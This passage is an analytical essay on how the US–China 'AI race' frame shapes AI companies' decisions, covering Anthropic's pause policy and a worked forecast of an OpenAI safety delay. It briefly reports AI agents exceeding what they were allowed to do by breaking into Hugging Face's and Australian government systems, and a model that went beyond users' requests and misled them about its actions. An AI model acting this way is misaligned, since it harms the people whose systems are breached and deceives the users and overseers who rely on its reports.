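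Third states have interests of their own too. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The Australian government later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on its websites. This gives Australia a reason to want stricter rules for an American company, even though the race frame places it on the American team as an ally. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that middle powers will try to build AI outside both camps, which would also give developers more customers and regulators to consider.

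| Actor | Power over a developer | Documented act | Expectation from the race frame alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival US companies | Win its customers and staff, or copy its safety practices | Their leaders backed a slowdown | They reject anything that might help China |
| Investors | Fund it, or sell its shares | Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay | The shares fall |
| Chip sellers | Supply it and its competitors | Nvidia opposed export controls | They keep advanced chips from China |
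| Cloud providers | Rent it computing power | A trade body for Amazon and Microsoft opposed stricter controls | They support the controls |
| Customers | Pay it, or choose another model | US startups resisted limits on Chinese open-weight models | They buy American |
| Staff | Leave, or raise the alarm | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | They stay and help their side win |
| Outside evaluators | Publish findings that worry regulators and customers | METR reported how fast Anthropic was advancing | The company keeps outsiders away |
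| Regulators and courts | Fine, delay or forbid | Florida sued OpenAI | Governments protect their own companies |
| Towns | Refuse a site | Opposition grew enough for an industry-funded group to blame China | They accept data centres for the national good |
| Third states | Restrict it, or buy elsewhere | Australia traced activity on its websites to OpenAI's agents | They follow one of the two powers |

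These acts were chosen as examples of each actor's influence, so counting the surprises would not show how often the race frame fails. A list of presidential statements would make the frame look much better. Some of the expectations are also debatable. For example, a company with a comfortable lead might delay for six weeks without giving up the race, and its investors might understand that.

### How companies use the frame

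Companies also help spread the race frame. Transformer's history draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors into how technology companies have used the frame to influence policy. According to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

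Defence contractors used the race argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the Pentagon may have had good reasons to spend more regardless of what contractors said.

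By 2024, opponents of AI regulation were using the race frame to argue against it. California's SB 1047 was the first American bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but this does not prove that the warning persuaded him.

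Politicians from both US parties describe AI as a contest with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for sensible regulation that would not slow companies down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites the hearing, argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

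OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI action plan, also from 2025, mention China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Because the rivalry is offered as a reason for every proposal, it doesn't help a forecaster work out which ones the company would give up in a negotiation.

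The frame can even support opposite policies:

| Organisation | What it wanted | Argument about China | Likely commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Looser export controls | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | More chip sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily | Chinese competitors with fewer chips |
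| OpenAI | More data centres and fewer copyright limits | American AI must prevail over authoritarian AI | More computing power and cheaper training data |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No SB 1047 | The bill would let China take the lead | Fewer rules for the companies it invests in |

Nvidia and Anthropic can both be sincere and still disagree, because they define winning differently. If the winner is whoever reaches AGI first, it makes sense to keep chips away from China. But several Trump officials doubt that AGI is close, and David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant a world that ran on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China helps America win. When a company says it wants America to win, an analyst should ask what would count as a win, and then how the company earns its money.

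A forecaster who asked the second question would have predicted all four positions in the table. This is weaker evidence for the question's usefulness than it seems, because it is easy to find a commercial motive for a position we already know. A fair test would be to predict companies' positions on the next export rule before they announce them.

The race frame can be worth money. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them support from their own government and possibly from others. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay on the race. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

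### Interested parties can be sincere and right

None of this shows that the companies are wrong about China. A Norland shipbuilder who warns that Sudland is arming would profit from new orders, but Sudland may still be arming. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race story have legitimate concerns. An investor who puts money into chips and power stations after predicting an AI boom may simply believe the prediction.

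Arguments for the frame also need an answer on their merits. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that computing power will probably decide the contest, that China's best chips are much less capable than America's, and that the outcome will affect whether AI serves free or authoritarian systems. Who profits from his claim about chips doesn't affect whether it is true.

A speaker's interest in a claim changes how much we learn from hearing it. Warnings that cost the speaker money are rarer and are much stronger evidence. Suppose an AI company wants lighter regulation, and the probability that it warns that China is catching up is 0.9 if this is true and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so the warning should move an analyst only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose a chip seller asks for tighter limits on its own exports. If the analyst thinks the probability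 of this is 0.2 if China is catching up and 0.05 if it isn't, the ratio is 4 and the analyst should move from 50% to 80%.

Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The article is somewhat more credible on who spread the race story because it names Anthropic's chief executive among them despite those links.

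Calls for restraint raise the same problem. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, his company, Anthropic, was leading them and preparing to sell shares. A leader has a commercial reason to want everyone to move at an agreed pace. But a worried leader would make the same proposal, so we can infer little about Amodei's motives from it. We could infer more if Anthropic chose to delay while its competitors carried on.

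### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic had promised such a delay in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that had no such unilateral commitment.

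Anyone who believed in a race with China could have predicted the change, because a country risks losing a race if its companies stop. But the change would also make sense if Anthropic were worried about OpenAI. Anthropic's documents contain some clues about which explanation is better.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as its main reason. The risk to society depends on what all AI developers do. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

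Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in an announcement on the same day:

- Tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
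- The political climate had turned against regulation, and government action on safety had been slow.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security against foreign intelligence services as "currently not possible".

Neither document names a competitor that made the change necessary. The announcement mentions OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only to say that they had adopted similar policies, and neither document mentions China. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but the quoted part doesn't name any competitors.

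An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In it, "highly capable" describes a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
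| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Under these commitments, Anthropic has not promised to delay at all if even one careless competitor is close behind. An American company could release Anthropic from its commitments as easily as a Chinese one. This fits a worry about competitors in general better than a worry about China in particular, though a company might leave China out of a public document for diplomatic reasons. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

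The size of each lead also suggests that a short pause would mostly help American competitors. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. After a four-month pause, it would be two months behind the American company and still five months ahead of the Chinese one. This argument fails if Chinese developers are only two or three months behind, as some analysts believe.

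China matters more to Anthropic's view of a long halt than of a short pause. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. So the race frame helps explain why Anthropic rejects a complete stop, but competition among American companies probably better explains why it wouldn't promise to pause briefly on its own.

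Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the company's promises, though he gave it credit for announcing the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the new policy, defended it in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. He said he had always expected fundamental revisions, and that his earlier writing had discussed "escape clauses" for cases where a less careful developer was about to pull ahead. Other participants replied that Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as binding. One objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and another raised the leaders' financial stake in the company.

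Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, so any forecast that relies on one of its clauses should allow for the chance that the clause will change. If there is an 80% chance that a clause will still be in force and a 90% chance that the company will then follow it, the chance of both is 72%.

Nine months after the February change, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model without waiting for competitors, so the change did not mean that it would never slow down alone. Scripps News reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues. But more than 100 employees were moving to safety and related work, on top of dozens who had already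 moved, so the company gave something up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not. That is frustratingly vague, but it fits both February and November, and it implies that the probability of Anthropic slowing down alone is neither 0 nor 100%.

### Forecasting a safety delay at OpenAI

OpenAI is a better subject for a forecast, because Anthropic has already announced its delay. On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reported that, in tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what users asked for and misled them about what it had done. OpenAI had reportedly planned to release it as early as October.

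A question about whether this will happen again might read: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will OpenAI announce that it is postponing or cancelling the general release of a flagship model, and give safety or security as a reason?" A statement by a named executive counts, but a delay announced before 1 January does not. The question will miss any delay that OpenAI keeps quiet about. It will also count a delay for which safety is only an excuse, because outsiders could rarely prove that it was one.

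All the weights and probabilities below are invented. An analyst who relies on the race frame alone might say 5%, reasoning that a company racing China would hold back a model only if it was badly broken. A second analyst considers four possible main influences on the decision and weights them the way Norland's analysts weighted their explanations of the border build-up.

| Main influence on the release | Weight | Chance of an announced safety delay | Share of forecast |
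|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| Revenue and market share | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Lawsuits and regulators | 15% | 45% | 6.75 points |
| Safety staff and recruits | 15% | 55% | 8.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | 23 points |

If the analyst rescales the weights to total 100% after each addition, the forecast rises from 5% to 11% with commercial incentives, then to 17% with regulators and 23% with staff. Regulators and staff together have less weight than the race, but they account for almost two-thirds of the final figure.

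If OpenAI announces a delay, the first analyst's Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.90 and the second's 0.59. If it doesn't, they will score about 0.003 and 0.05. The second forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance of an announced delay is above 14%.

New evidence would change the weights. The next table assumes the analyst sees one of the listed events before the period begins. Each of the four middle columns shows how likely that event is if a particular influence is the main one.

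| Event | Race | Revenue | Regulators | Staff | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves many researchers from capabilities to safety | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Safety staff resign in protest, and a release goes ahead on time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% |
| A US rival releases a stronger model, and OpenAI hurries its own | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 20% |
| A Chinese company releases a stronger model, and OpenAI hurries its own | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 15% |

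OpenAI speeds up in both of the last two rows, but the weight on the race falls from 40% to 30% if an American rival prompted the rush and rises from 40% to 56% if a Chinese company did. So OpenAI speeding up is poor evidence until we know whose model prompted it.

Other events would change the chance of a delay in a row rather than the weights. After seeing Anthropic's shares rise, the analyst might decide that investors are more tolerant of delays and raise the figure in the revenue row from 20% to 30%, which would make the forecast 26%. A law that allowed the government to block a release would raise the chance in every row, whatever OpenAI's motives.

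The analyst should also compare the 23% with recent experience. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists AI incidents and safety delays from July 2026 onwards, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Two of the four, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that they were holding back models for safety reasons, a rate of 50% over about half a year. But four companies are a tiny sample, and there were several alarming break-ins by AI agents in that half-year. A list of safety news is also likely to leave out companies that had neither incidents nor delays.

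Even so, anyone who keeps the 23% needs a reason to expect a calmer six months. Reducing the weight on the race from 40% to 20%, and dividing the difference proportionally among the other influences, gives 29%. Removing the race altogether gives only 35%. To get near 50%, the analyst would also have to believe that customers, regulators or staff are more likely to cause a delay than the table assumes.
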